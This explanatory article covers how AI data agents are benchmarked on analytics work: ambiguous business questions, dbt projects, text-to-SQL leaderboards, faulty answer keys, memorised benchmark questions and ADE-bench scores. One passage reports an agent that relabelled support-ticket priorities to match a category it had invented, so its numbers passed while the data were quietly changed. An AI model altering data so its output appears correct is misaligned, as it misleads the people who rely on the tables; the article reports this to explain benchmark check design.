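# Benchmarking AI agents on analytics work: vague business questions, messy data and the choice of tables

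## What does analytics work involve besides writing SQL?

Data analytics means using an organisation's records to answer questions such as how many customers left last month, which products lose money, or whether an advertising campaign paid for itself. Analysts do much of this work in SQL, the standard language for retrieving and summarising data in a database. Language models now write SQL well, and companies have begun to give them more of the analyst's job. A data agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools (SQL, Python, files) to answer data questions or change the tables behind the answers. Research groups and software companies have built benchmarks to compare these agents, each a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the answers.

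Writing the query is a small part of the job. An analyst must first find out what the person asking means by "customer" or "revenue", find the tables that hold the relevant data, and decide anything else the request leaves unclear. The difficulty depends on how the company stores its data and on conventions that may be unwritten.

### Tables, layers and definitions

A data warehouse is a central database into which a company copies data from many separate systems, such as orders from the web shop, payments from the payment provider and contacts from the sales team's software. The schema is the list of the database's tables and columns, with their names, types and links. OpenAI's warehouse held 70,000 datasets in January 2026, according to *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), and 90,000 in May, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026).

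Raw copies are awkward to work with because each source system has its own names and formats. One may record money in cents and another in dollars, for example. Many data teams therefore use dbt, a tool for organising SQL, to build cleaner tables from the raw copies. According to dbt Labs' *SQL models*, a dbt model (unrelated to a language model) is a single SQL `select` statement in its own file. Running dbt turns that statement into a table in the warehouse, or into a view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table. Each model uses the `ref` function to refer to the other models it draws on, and dbt uses these references to work out the order in which to build them.

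dbt Labs' *How we structure our dbt projects* recommends three layers and demonstrates them on an invented restaurant, the Jaffle Shop, which has its own database of orders and customers and takes payments through the processor Stripe. In the staging layer each source table gets one model that only tidies it: the model renames columns, fixes types and converts cents to dollars. The intermediate layer combines the tidy tables and changes their shape, for instance by rearranging the payments so that each order takes up one row. The last layer consists of marts, tables for everyday use that each describe something the business cares about, such as customers or orders. dbt Labs' *Staging* warns against splitting the staging layer by department, because marketing and finance may then end up with different basic tables of orders. Even a project that follows this advice contains a raw copy of the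 orders, a staged version and a mart. A search for "orders" finds all three.

These tables may also differ in grain, which is what one row stands for, such as one order, one payment or one customer per month. The Kimball Group, which taught an influential method of warehouse design, tells designers to declare the grain before they choose what a table will measure. A warehouse normally holds each sale in one table and daily totals in another, according to TDWI (2026), an education body for data professionals. Combining tables without checking their grain can produce wrong totals. If a $100 order is joined to its three items, the order total appears on three rows, and summing that column gives $300.

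Metrics such as revenue also need agreed definitions. A semantic layer is a maintained file of these definitions, which tools and agents can query instead of adding up columns themselves. dbt Labs' *dbt Semantic Layer* describes a version in which a team defines a metric once, and any later change to the definition reaches every tool that uses it.

Much of what an analyst needs is business context, which is knowledge about a company that is not recorded in its tables, such as definitions, conventions, exceptions and past decisions. Xu and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI in which an employee asked why use of one product feature had dipped in December. The recorded numbers had fallen because a logging fault that began in mid-November left usage undercounted. An analyst with access to the table alone would have reported a decline in use.

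### How a data agent works

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can't open a database. It needs a harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, prompts and a loop to work in. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two common harnesses. Suppose somebody asks how many orders came in last month. The model outputs a request to list the tables, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then picks a table and writes a query, which the harness also runs. If the database returns an error or an empty result, the model can revise the query and try again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another request.

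Hard questions can take many rounds. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose data lie in several databases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex made about 13 tool calls per question on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code made about 30. The two agents differ in both model and harness, so the gap could come from either or both. The same caution applies to most scores for data agents.

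### Meaning, tables and vague requests

AI Council's *Benchmarking AI Agents Against Realistic Analytical Tasks with ADE-bench* describes a talk by the makers of ADE-bench, a benchmark for agents that work on dbt projects. According to this account, analytics work is difficult to test because, before writing a query, analysts must work out the business context behind the question, find the right tables in a messy database and make subjective decisions about vaguely defined problems.

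Analytics work involves finding out what a business term means to the person using it. In *Building a better data agent benchmark*, Benn Stancil, who founded the analytics company Mode and worked on ADE-bench, gives the example of the word "account". He grants that an agent can count the rows in a table of accounts, but the marketing, sales and engineering teams may each define an account differently. As a hypothetical example, marketing might count every company on its mailing list, sales only those with a signed contract, and engineering every login. The standard schema of Salesforce, software in which sales teams keep their customer records, contains 24 different account objects (roughly, tables). An agent has to know who is asking, and for what purpose, before it can decide what to count.

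Even when a question's meaning is clear, several tables may seem to fit it. One OpenAI employee complained to Xu and colleagues of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, such as whether they include people who use ChatGPT without logging in. ByteByteGo explains that the schema is little help because two such tables can both have a `user_id` column and look almost identical. An agent that picks the wrong one will miscount users even if its SQL is correct.

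Some requests can be interpreted in several ways. Stancil's example is "Which marketing campaign performed the best?" The best campaign might be the one that brought in the most sales, profit or new customers, over a week or a year. OpenAI's agent asks a clarifying question in such cases. If it gets no reply, it uses a default, such as taking a question about business growth to mean the last seven or 30 days. This lets it continue, but it may answer a question the person did not have in mind. Occasionally the data cannot support any answer and the right response is to say so, which researchers call abstention.

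### One request, four hidden decisions

These difficulties usually occur together, in requests that look routine. In one example from DataBench, a benchmark of realistic business requests by the data analysis software company Hex, the finance department asks how order volume and booked value are changing in each sales channel. Hex's *Introducing DataBench* lists at least four decisions that an agent must get right but the request does not mention.

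The agent must first choose which date to use. Every order has a time when the customer created it and a time when it reached the warehouse. The delay between them varies, particularly around a system migration, so an order can fall in March by one date and in April by the other. The agent must also decide whether to count cancelled orders. This company's documented convention is to include them in booked volume, so leaving them out, as many analysts would, makes every monthly total wrong. The company also once renamed its mobile channel without updating the older rows, so the data contains both "mobile" and "mobile_app". A chart drawn directly from that column would show one line that stops and another that starts.

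Last, five columns could each be read as revenue. The semantic layer's default measure is a correct figure for revenue, but it isn't the one that finance people mean by "booked". With two dates, two treatments of cancelled orders, two treatments of the channel labels and five revenue columns, the request allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 different queries.

The example company, an office-supplies business called Shorelane Commerce, is fictional. Hex's *How we built a lab to evaluate data agents* describes how Hex staff deliberately gave it a history of untidy decisions, including a merger that left customer data half combined. They say real customers' warehouses are messier still.

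The following table uses invented figures to show the arithmetic in a smaller case. Somebody asks for the value of mobile orders in April.

| order_id | created_at | loaded_at | channel | status | amount ($) | amount after discount ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 30 March | 1 April | mobile | complete | 100 | 90 |
| 102 | 12 April | 13 April | mobile | complete | 200 | 180 |
| 103 | 20 April | 21 April | mobile_app | cancelled | 150 | 150 |
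| 104 | 25 April | 26 April | web | complete | 80 | 80 |
| 105 | 29 April | 2 May | mobile_app | complete | 120 | 110 |

One analyst writes this query:

```sql
select sum(amount)
from orders
where channel in ('mobile', 'mobile_app')
  and created_at between '2026-04-01' and '2026-04-30'
```

It adds up orders 102, 103 and 105 and returns $470. A colleague adds the line `and status <> 'cancelled'` and gets $320. Both readings are reasonable: $470 is what customers ordered, and $320 is what the company can expect to collect. Both queries run without errors. Changing the first query to select by loading date gives $450, using the discounted amount gives $440, and searching for only the label "mobile" gives $200.

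If this company counts cancelled orders as booked, $320 is a silent error, meaning a wrong answer from a query that ran with no sign of a mistake. The silent error would be $470 if the company excluded them. The query and the data are the same under either convention, so inspecting the SQL can't settle which total is right.

Silent errors matter particularly for agents because the model gets no message prompting it to fix them. If the model leaves out a bracket, the database rejects the query with an error message, which the harness passes back so that the model can repair the query. A misreading of "booked" produces no such message. Hex found that current models often handle such complications well, but when they miss one, they receive no sign of it. Faulty SQL can also run without an error, and Xu and colleagues list joins that multiply rows and unhandled empty cells among the usual causes.

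An agent can also get a number nearly right by the wrong method. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an internal agent at an online marketplace. When asked to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before, the agent gave headline figures within about 0.3% of an expert's. But it took them from a different table than the one the company prescribes for revenue, so the close match gave no assurance that its next answer would be right.

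### What a benchmark contains and how it counts success

A benchmark for data agents has four parts. The environment is the database the agent works in and any files, documents and tools it may use. The task is the request. The answer key holds the correct result, and the grader is whatever compares the agent's work with that key. In the mobile example, the environment would be a copy of the warehouse and the company's written conventions, the task would be the question about April, the answer key would be $470, and the grader could be a short program that looks for that number in the reply. Ma and colleagues use such programs and allow numeric answers a small tolerance. When a reply consists of advice or explanation, designers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer, usually against a written rubric.

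Vague requests make it hard to write an answer key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. "Which marketing campaign performed the best?" does not meet that standard until somebody defines "best", which makes it a different and easier question. Ma and colleagues left open-ended questions out of their benchmark because they lack a single stable answer, but Stancil argues that a good benchmark cannot ignore them, since they are what people actually ask.

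An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run each task several times and call each attempt a trial. The simplest score is pass@1, the probability that one trial succeeds. Testers estimate it for each task as c/n, where c is the number of successes in n trials, and average these estimates across tasks to get the benchmark's score.

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that most benchmarks now use:

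pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from the failures alone. The fraction is therefore the chance that k trials picked at random from the n all failed, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 2 of 5 trials and k is 3, there are 10 ways to choose three trials, and only one contains only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Calculating pass@3 from the agent's pass@1 of 0.4, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)³, gives 0.784, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased; its results are too low on average.

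pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run ten candidate programs through automatic tests and keep one that works. A manager with three different revenue totals has no such test. For business questions the more telling figure is Pass^3, the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed. An agent with a 75% chance on every task has a pass@3 of about 98% and a Pass^3 of about 42% (0.75³). A second agent might always solve the same three quarters of the tasks and always fail the rest. Its pass@1 would also be 75%, but so would its Pass^3, and its users could learn which questions to trust it with.

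*SWE Atlas (2026)*, a benchmark for programming agents, found that pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as Pass^3 scores. Kolli and colleagues looked for the same instability between runs in analytics by giving their agent 50 business questions three times each. With the more capable of two model configurations, the agent changed its tables or its reading of the question on 41 of the 50, and it was fully stable on one.

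## Why are high text-to-SQL scores not enough?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning one question in ordinary language into one SQL query. Researchers worked on it for years before anyone built data agents, and companies still quote its public leaderboards when they release new systems. The best scores are now high enough to suggest that analytics work is nearly solved.

### What a text-to-SQL benchmark assumes

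Each item in a text-to-SQL benchmark consists of a database, a question and a gold query, which is a reference SQL query whose result counts as the right answer. Testers run the system's query and the gold query on the same database and compare the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the two results match, so a system's query can pass even if it is written quite differently from the gold query.

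*The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026), published by the database company ClickHouse, identifies four assumptions behind benchmarks of this kind: the model receives the schema at the start, it gets one attempt, a single gold query exists, and a matching result counts as success. The third assumption also requires each question to have a single meaning. An annotator could use the question about April's mobile orders only after specifying whether cancelled orders count.

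Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, points out that a question with two defensible readings, or one that the data cannot answer, has no single correct SQL query to compare with, so benchmark designers either drop it or grade it against an arbitrary choice. Lee wrote 400 tasks on two synthetic warehouses, and in roughly half of them the right response is a clarifying question, an abstention or a refusal. Two baseline systems, one of them a model with 32 billion parameters, produced SQL that ran but got only 27.5% to 30% of the tasks right. These were small models that Lee prompted directly, so we can infer little from these figures about the best current agents, but they do show that a system can write valid SQL and still get most tasks wrong.

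### From Spider to Spider 2.0

Spider, released in 2018, made it standard to test systems across many subjects. Most earlier datasets covered only one, so a system could succeed by learning the tables of a single database. Spider's databases were small, with a handful of tables each.

BIRD followed in 2023 with larger databases and messier data. The benchmark's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases, whose values often keep the odd formats of their sources. Questions can come with a note of external knowledge. One such note states that a certain kind of loan requires the account type to be the owner, so the system can filter for that type. On the test questions, ChatGPT scored 39.3% with the notes and 26.8% without them. In a company, the analyst would have to find the information in these notes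 first.

In 2024 the group behind Spider released a much harder successor, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. It has 632 problems on databases that often have more than 1,000 columns and sit in cloud systems such as BigQuery and Snowflake, each with its own SQL dialect. The queries often exceed 100 lines. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 86.6% of the original Spider but only 10.1% of these problems. Systems can explore the database over many steps instead of having to answer in a single attempt. The version that companies quote most, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions on Snowflake and supplies prepared documentation for every database. A separate version has 68 tasks on dbt projects.

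The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow rose from 23.8% at release to 90.3% at the end of May 2026. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark built on a simulated food-delivery company, reports that it had reached 96.7% by 24 September. The top BIRD entry on that date had scored 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for a group of data engineers and database students.

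According to Google Cloud, BIRD also has a track for single trained models, which restricts the retrieval steps and agent frameworks that raise scores on the main leaderboard. Google's Gemini-SQL2 led that track in June 2026 with 80.04%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 72.8%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The best systems therefore still seem to score about ten points below people on BIRD.

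### Mistakes in the answer keys

All these percentages measure agreement with gold queries, many of which are wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the questions researchers use for their own testing. They also audited the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose gold queries were public at the time.

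The researchers started with an AI agent running on OpenAI's o3 model. For each item, the agent wrote small queries, each testing one point about the gold query, and reported anything that looked wrong or ambiguous. Two authors independently judged every flagged item, running further queries and looking up the subject matter, and all four authors discussed the cases on which the two disagreed. They upheld 228 of the agent's 274 reports on BIRD. When a mistake kept recurring, they searched for it in other questions on the same database, and for BIRD they added the errors that the company Arcwise had reported earlier. In total, they counted faults in 263 of the BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0-Snow items (62.8%).

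One faulty BIRD question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The annotators' note equates those grades with "K-12", and the gold query sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment, which also includes kindergarten. Suppose one school has 300 pupils in grades 1 to 12 and 60 in kindergarten, and another has 330 and 10. The gold query picks the first school because its total is 360 rather than 340, although the second has more pupils in grades 1 to 12. A system that left out the kindergarten pupils would be marked wrong.

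One Spider 2.0-Snow query contains a mistake that is easy to make. The question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for building a point takes the longitude first, but the annotators put the latitude first. Their query runs without an error and searches for weather in northern Ukraine.

Jin and Zhu sort the faults into four types. An item can have more than one.

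| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 faulty items) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty items) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 | The question asks about utility patents, and the query includes other patents |
| The query misreads the tables or their contents | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows, and the query does not add them up |
| The annotators got the subject matter wrong | 28 | 9 | The K-12 question |
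| The question is unclear | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a diagnosis column, and "doctor's diagnosis" could mean either |

Misreading tables is the most common fault on both benchmarks. In the California schools database, a column called `rtype` separates schools from school districts. Five gold queries about schools don't filter on it, so they include districts too. The annotators had labelled the column "unuseful" in the schema description they gave to the systems.

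The headline rates include unclear questions, so they are not the share of gold queries that return a wrong number. Some of the judgements are also strict. BIRD's notes, for example, calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which Jin and Zhu count as a fault because the result can be a year out. Their figure for Spider 2.0-Snow covers only 121 of the 547 questions in the August 2025 version, and the benchmark's makers updated the gold queries that October. An earlier version of the audit, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, put the rate at 66.1%. The rates could also be too low, because the auditors did not check by hand every item that the agent had passed.

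*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) also reports flawed labels, which caused more than two-thirds of the apparent failures that it examined from a strong system on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA. The team behind the audit later checked 2,500 items from BIRD's training data and found that 52.1% of the gold queries were incorrect (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Putting Task Expertise into RL*). BIRD's headline scores come from a hidden test set that outsiders cannot audit, but the similar error rates in BIRD's other two sets suggest that the hidden set has the same problem.

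These errors occur even in benchmarks that were checked carefully. BIRD's team had two annotators work independently on each question before an expert reviewed it, and released a cleaned set in 2023. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its items in a first round of checks and another 5% in a second. Tomitsuka and colleagues offer a better explanation than carelessness, which is that writing an answer key for real data requires solving the task. An annotator new to a database can misread a column or pick the wrong date as easily as an agent can, and neither gets an error message.

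### How the mistakes affect scores and rankings

A faulty answer key matters less if it lowers every system's score equally. To test this, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's 1,534 development questions, corrected the 48 that had faults, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions.

Twelve of the 16 systems scored higher on the corrected version of the 100 questions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, MAC-SQL rose nine places, and two other systems fell nine. The rankings before and after correction had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. The sample seems to represent the full set of 1,534 questions well, since the original rankings on the two had a correlation of 0.85.

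Correcting only the gold queries turned 12 of CHESS's wrong answers into right ones. In 11 of these cases, the query CHESS had written for the original question already matched the corrected gold query. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that makes SQL count each customer once even if that customer has several rows. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, also left it out on two of the same questions and received credit for both under the original gold queries.

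The new ranking of the 16 systems is uncertain. With 100 questions, a score near 75% has a sampling error of about four points, enough to move a system several places when other systems have similar scores. CHESS's 19-point gain is much too large to be explained by sampling error. A company that chose a system from the original ranking could easily have passed over one of the best.

Execution accuracy can also be too generous, because a wrong query sometimes returns the right result by luck. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the gold query sorts that text, so an 11-minute lap would rank as faster than a two-minute lap because "1" comes before "2". No lap in the database was long enough to expose the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added an invented 11-minute lap. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues,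 2026) presents a tool that automatically generates databases to expose such mistakes, with duplicates and empty cells that make two nearly identical queries return different results. Lucky matches mattered much less than wrong keys in the BIRD sample, where the rankings with and without the added rows had a correlation of 0.95.

All this makes 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow hard to interpret. If well over half the items still had faults, a system that understood every question perfectly would often disagree with the answer key and should score far lower. The makers' corrections since the audit may have removed many of the faults. But in December 2024 they also published all the expected answers so that teams could evaluate their own systems, and a team that adjusts its system until it matches those answers will also reproduce their mistakes. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of a high score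 comes from the corrections and how much from fitting to the published answers.

### Questions that models have seen before

The Spider questions and their gold queries have been on the internet since 2018, and language models train on text from the internet. Brown tested 28 models for signs that they had seen the questions in training. Brown gave each model the dataset's name and the first 60% of a question, told it to complete the question exactly, and then scored how similar its words were to the real ending, from 0 to 1.

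The model that had memorised the most reproduced the endings of Spider's development questions, the set researchers quote most, almost word for word, scoring 0.89. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on ClickHouse's own benchmark, scored 0.69 on the development questions and 0.43 on Spider's training questions. It scored 0.17 on the test questions, which Spider's makers published only in 2024. On ClickHouse's questions, which have never been published, it scored 0.06, about what chance word overlap would produce.

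The pattern is good evidence that Spider was in the models' training data, because similarity is lower for questions that are newer or less widely copied. But a model that has memorized a question hasn't necessarily memorized the gold query, and Brown did not measure how much memorization raises Spider scores. Brown expects the same problem with Spider 2.0 but did not run the probe on it.

Tomitsuka and colleagues found that 69.5% of the questions in Spider 2.0-Snow run on public datasets from Google's BigQuery, and another quarter use local files such as textbook and vendor samples. Tutorials and textbooks document many of these tables, so a model may have learned in training what the columns mean, which it can't do for a company's private warehouse. Ma and colleagues report that text-to-SQL systems do very badly on BEAVER, a benchmark that uses private warehouses.

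### How thinly the questions cover the databases

Tomitsuka and colleagues also counted the questions for each database in Spider 2.0-Snow. The 547 questions cover 152 databases. Half of the databases have at most two questions, and 54 have only one. The researchers work at TextQL, a company that has published a rival benchmark, but anyone can repeat their counts on the public files.

Many of the tables repeat the same structure. Of 13,022 tables whose definitions were available, only 2,599 had a distinct set of columns. One database holds 4,989 daily tables with identical columns, which together form a single event log. Without it, 67% of the remaining tables still have the same columns as another table. The median database has 11 distinct kinds of table.

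A database can therefore have many tables but offer little choice between them. An agent choosing among daily tables named `ga_sessions_20160801`, `ga_sessions_20160802` and so on needs only the date in the question. OpenAI's employees had the harder task of choosing between tables that looked alike but defined a user differently. Most questions also need few tables. Of the 276 questions with a public gold query, 41.7% have a query that reads a single table and 75% have one that reads at most two, if copies count as one. No query reads more than eight.

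These counts do not measure difficulty, as Tomitsuka and colleagues acknowledge, and a query on one table can be very hard to write. But they limit what a score can show about analytics work. A company's agent answers thousands of questions about one warehouse, so what it learns about a table or a convention helps it with later questions. A benchmark with one or two questions per database cannot show whether an agent learns a warehouse or whether its answers to related questions agree.

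### What the scores do establish

The high scores still reflect real progress. In 2024 the best models failed most Spider 2.0 questions, which have not changed since. Current systems can write long queries in an unfamiliar SQL dialect over hundreds of columns when the question is clear and the documentation is good.

Results on corrected data support this. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on BIRD questions that experts had checked and tested it on a corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev. The model wrote 16 queries for each question, and they used one from the largest group that returned the same result. Its accuracy exceeded BIRD's human score of 92.96%. The human score comes from BIRD's original questions, so the comparison is loose, but faulty answer keys and training examples could well account for most of the remaining gap between systems and people on the main leaderboard.

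Models also rarely fail now because their SQL won't run. Brown ran the 28 models on 201 questions that ClickHouse employees had put to the company's internal agent, and sorted the wrong answers by cause. Only four models had any failures from SQL that would not run, and these made up more than 2% of failures for only one of them. The agents could read error messages and try again, so some first attempts probably failed to run. The most common cause was a wrong plan, which accounted for 53% to 82% of the failures of every model that failed often enough to compare.

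Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions that span several databases. 90% of wrong answers came from bad planning or faulty implementation, and few from choosing the wrong data. But 15 of their 17 datasets have six tables or fewer, so an agent had little chance to choose the wrong table.

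## How are agents tested on building and repairing data models?

Data teams spend much of their time adding columns, cleaning up new sources and repairing tables that have started to give odd results. Answering a text-to-SQL question involves none of this work, because it leaves the database unchanged. People who do this work in dbt often call themselves analytics engineers. Mistakes in this work last longer than a wrong answer to one question, because they affect every later query on the faulty table.

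Benchmark designers give an agent a database and a dbt project, let it edit the files and run dbt, and then inspect the resulting tables.

### Building pipelines from scratch

Data reach a warehouse through a pipeline, a series of programs that copy records from the source systems and then reshape them. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025), from the University of Illinois group that later audited BIRD, was the first benchmark to cover the whole process of extracting, loading and transforming data (ELT). It has 100 pipelines with 835 source tables, from which the agent must produce 203 data models. The agent first writes configuration code that copies data into Snowflake from databases, web services and plain files. It then writes the dbt models, following a file that describes every column. In a customer table, for example, one column must contain the date of each customer's most expensive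 order, or the earliest such date if two orders tie.

The best agent at release was the open-source harness OpenHands CodeActAgent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It loaded the data correctly for 73% of the pipelines but got only 11.3% of the data models right.

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues reran the benchmark in March 2026 with SWE-Agent, another harness from the original study, and changed only the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-Agent had loaded 37% of the pipelines and built 2 of the 203 data models correctly. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it loaded 96% and built 46 correctly (22.7%).

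They then audited the 81 pipelines in which the agent's tables did not match the answer key, which had 660 mismatched columns in all. For each column, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a query that would reproduce the expected values exactly and compared it with the query the tested agent had written. A data engineer read every resulting report and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The benchmark was at fault for a third of the mismatched columns, and 82.7% of the 81 pipelines had at least one such column. Three other people classified a sample of 50 columns, and their verdicts on which was at fault agreed 94.7% of the time.

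Some of the faults were in the script that compared the tables, which rejected correct columns because of their format, such as how they expressed a percentage. The researchers made the script more tolerant and removed 30 columns whose expected values no reasonable query could produce. They kept columns with ambiguous descriptions, arguing that agents should be able to handle uncertainty. On the corrected version, the same agent and model got 66 of the 203 data models right, or 32.5%.

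The agent caused the other two thirds of the mismatched columns, so flaws in the benchmark explain only part of the low score. Newer models would probably do better, but one run of SWE-Agent took more than two days and cost $343, so the researchers tried only one upgrade.

### How ADE-bench works

Agents in ELT-Bench start with almost nothing and follow a detailed specification. Analytics engineers more often inherit a project that other people built and get requests of a sentence or two. ADE-bench tests agents in that situation. Stancil built it in 2025 with support from dbt Labs and Macro, a company whose product improves the context that analytical agents work with. Its design borrows from Spider 2.0 and from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work on the command line.

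Stancil originally wanted a leaderboard of models. He now thinks the benchmark is more useful for comparing ways of setting up an agent, partly because he expects larger gains from business context than from better models.

Each environment combines a dbt project with a database. Most of the projects have staging, intermediate and mart layers. The databases are DuckDB files, which can be queried on a laptop without a server, and scripts can copy them into Snowflake. Stancil decided against supporting more databases because the leading models rarely make errors because of differences between SQL dialects.

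*Introducing ADE-bench* (Chubb, 2026) describes projects with hundreds of tables, several of which could represent the same thing. Some of the benchmark's projects are smaller, such as `helixops_saas`, which Joel Labes of dbt Labs added in March 2026. It covers a software company's accounts, subscriptions, invoices and support tickets, and has 28 dbt models built from 11 raw tables (*feat(helixops_saas): add shared dbt project and 17 benchmark tasks*, 2026). The raw data are deliberately messy, and Labes stored every column as text to keep them that way.

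One of the new tasks, `helixops_saas006`, shows how the benchmark runs. The agent must add a column called `net_mrr` to the "account 360", a mart with one row of facts per account. MRR stands for monthly recurring revenue. The request defines it as the contracted price less discount, divided by 12 if the account pays annually. ADE-bench handles the task in six steps:

1. It starts a Docker container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and loads the project and the database into it. For a Snowflake run, it also makes a temporary copy of the Snowflake database.
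2. It runs the task's setup script. Here the script applies a patch, a file of line-by-line edits that turns the shared project into the starting state for this task. In many tasks the patch breaks something on purpose. In `helixops_saas014`, for instance, a column of API calls is missing from the staging layer upwards, and the agent has to restore it through a chain of six intermediate models.
3. It gives the agent the sandbox and the request, and waits until the agent declares itself finished.
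4. It records every change the agent made to the files.
5. It runs the tests, which mostly compare the agent's tables with an answer key.
6. It saves the results and the agent's log, then deletes the container.

In the `net_mrr` task, the agent can fall into the trap of recalculating from raw inputs a figure that an intermediate model already provides. The model, `int_account_billing_snapshot`, has the figure in its `effective_monthly_value_usd` column, so the agent only needs to carry that column through to the mart. For an account with 50 seats at $240 each per year and a 10% discount, both methods give 50 × 240 × 0.9 / 12 = $900 a month.

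Comparing tables therefore can't distinguish the two solutions. The difference matters later, when finance changes its discount rule and somebody updates only one copy of the formula. Labes added a check that searches the mart's final SQL for the name of the existing column and fails the task if the name is missing.

Other tasks needed similar checks. In one, the agent must set response-time targets for support tickets of each priority. During testing, an agent gave its new table a "standard" priority where the data said "low", then relabelled the tickets to match. Every number was still correct. Labes then added two checks that search for the word "standard", one in the new data files and one in the SQL. Rules like these catch poor workmanship that a table comparison misses, but they are strict about form and could fail a sound solution that nobody foresaw.

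dbt Labs' *ADE-bench* explains how task writers test the tasks themselves. A dummy agent called `sage` runs the stored solution, and if any test then fails, the task is faulty. The HelixOps tasks also go through a run in which no agent does any work, which should fail. `helixops_saas017` is an intended exception: the request is for a department column that already exists, so leaving the project alone is correct.

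A task counts as solved only if every test passes. Task authors can list several acceptable versions of a table, or leave out columns that change from day to day. Labes had to exclude a count of days since each user's last login because it would have stopped matching the answer key the next day. He also found that answer keys he generated on a computer set to New Zealand time were 12 hours ahead of the test server.

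### ADE-bench scores

The published scores come from companies whose products the scores help promote. Chubb reports that dbt Labs, which sells dbt tools, ran the benchmark with Codex and GPT-5.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI Expands Towards Supporting Any Data, Anywhere* (2026) compares the company's coding agent with Claude Code on the same model. Mitra's *DinoAI v3.0* (2026) gives results for an agent from Paradime, which sells tools for dbt users. The data company Altimate used its own harness to test Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and anandgupta42 (2026) published the results in *docs*.

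| Published | Run by | Harness and model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | dbt Labs | Codex, GPT-5.1 | 56% |
| January 2026 | dbt Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% |
| February 2026 | Snowflake | Cortex Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 of 43 (65%) |
| February 2026 | Snowflake | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| April 2026 | Paradime | DinoAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 of 43 (88%) |
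| April 2026 | Paradime | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| May 2026 | Altimate | altimate-code, Kimi K2.6 | 61 of 75 (81%) |

These percentages do not all cover the same tasks. The February and April runs used 43 tasks. Labes's 17 HelixOps tasks joined the main version on 30 March, bringing it to 60, but Paradime's run two days later did not include them. A few later additions would explain the 63 that Snowflake counted in August. Harbor Hub, a site for sharing benchmarks, lists a copy with 48 tasks on its *dbt-labs* page.

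Altimate's 75 is a count of trials. ADE-bench has several wordings for some requests and runs each one separately, which Altimate says turns about 45 tasks into 75 to 80 trials. A second tally, which includes earlier attempts that Altimate never reran, gives 59 of 78, or 76%.

With 43 tasks, a score near 60% has a sampling error of about seven points, so luck could easily explain Snowflake's lead of three tasks over Claude Code, but not Paradime's lead of 21. Mitra credits the harness for Paradime's lead, arguing that both agents ran on Sonnet 4.6, but according to the same article, DinoAI sends its hardest work to the stronger Claude Opus. The baseline also looks weak. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 40% of the tasks in Paradime's run, while the older Sonnet 4.5 had solved 56% in dbt Labs' run.

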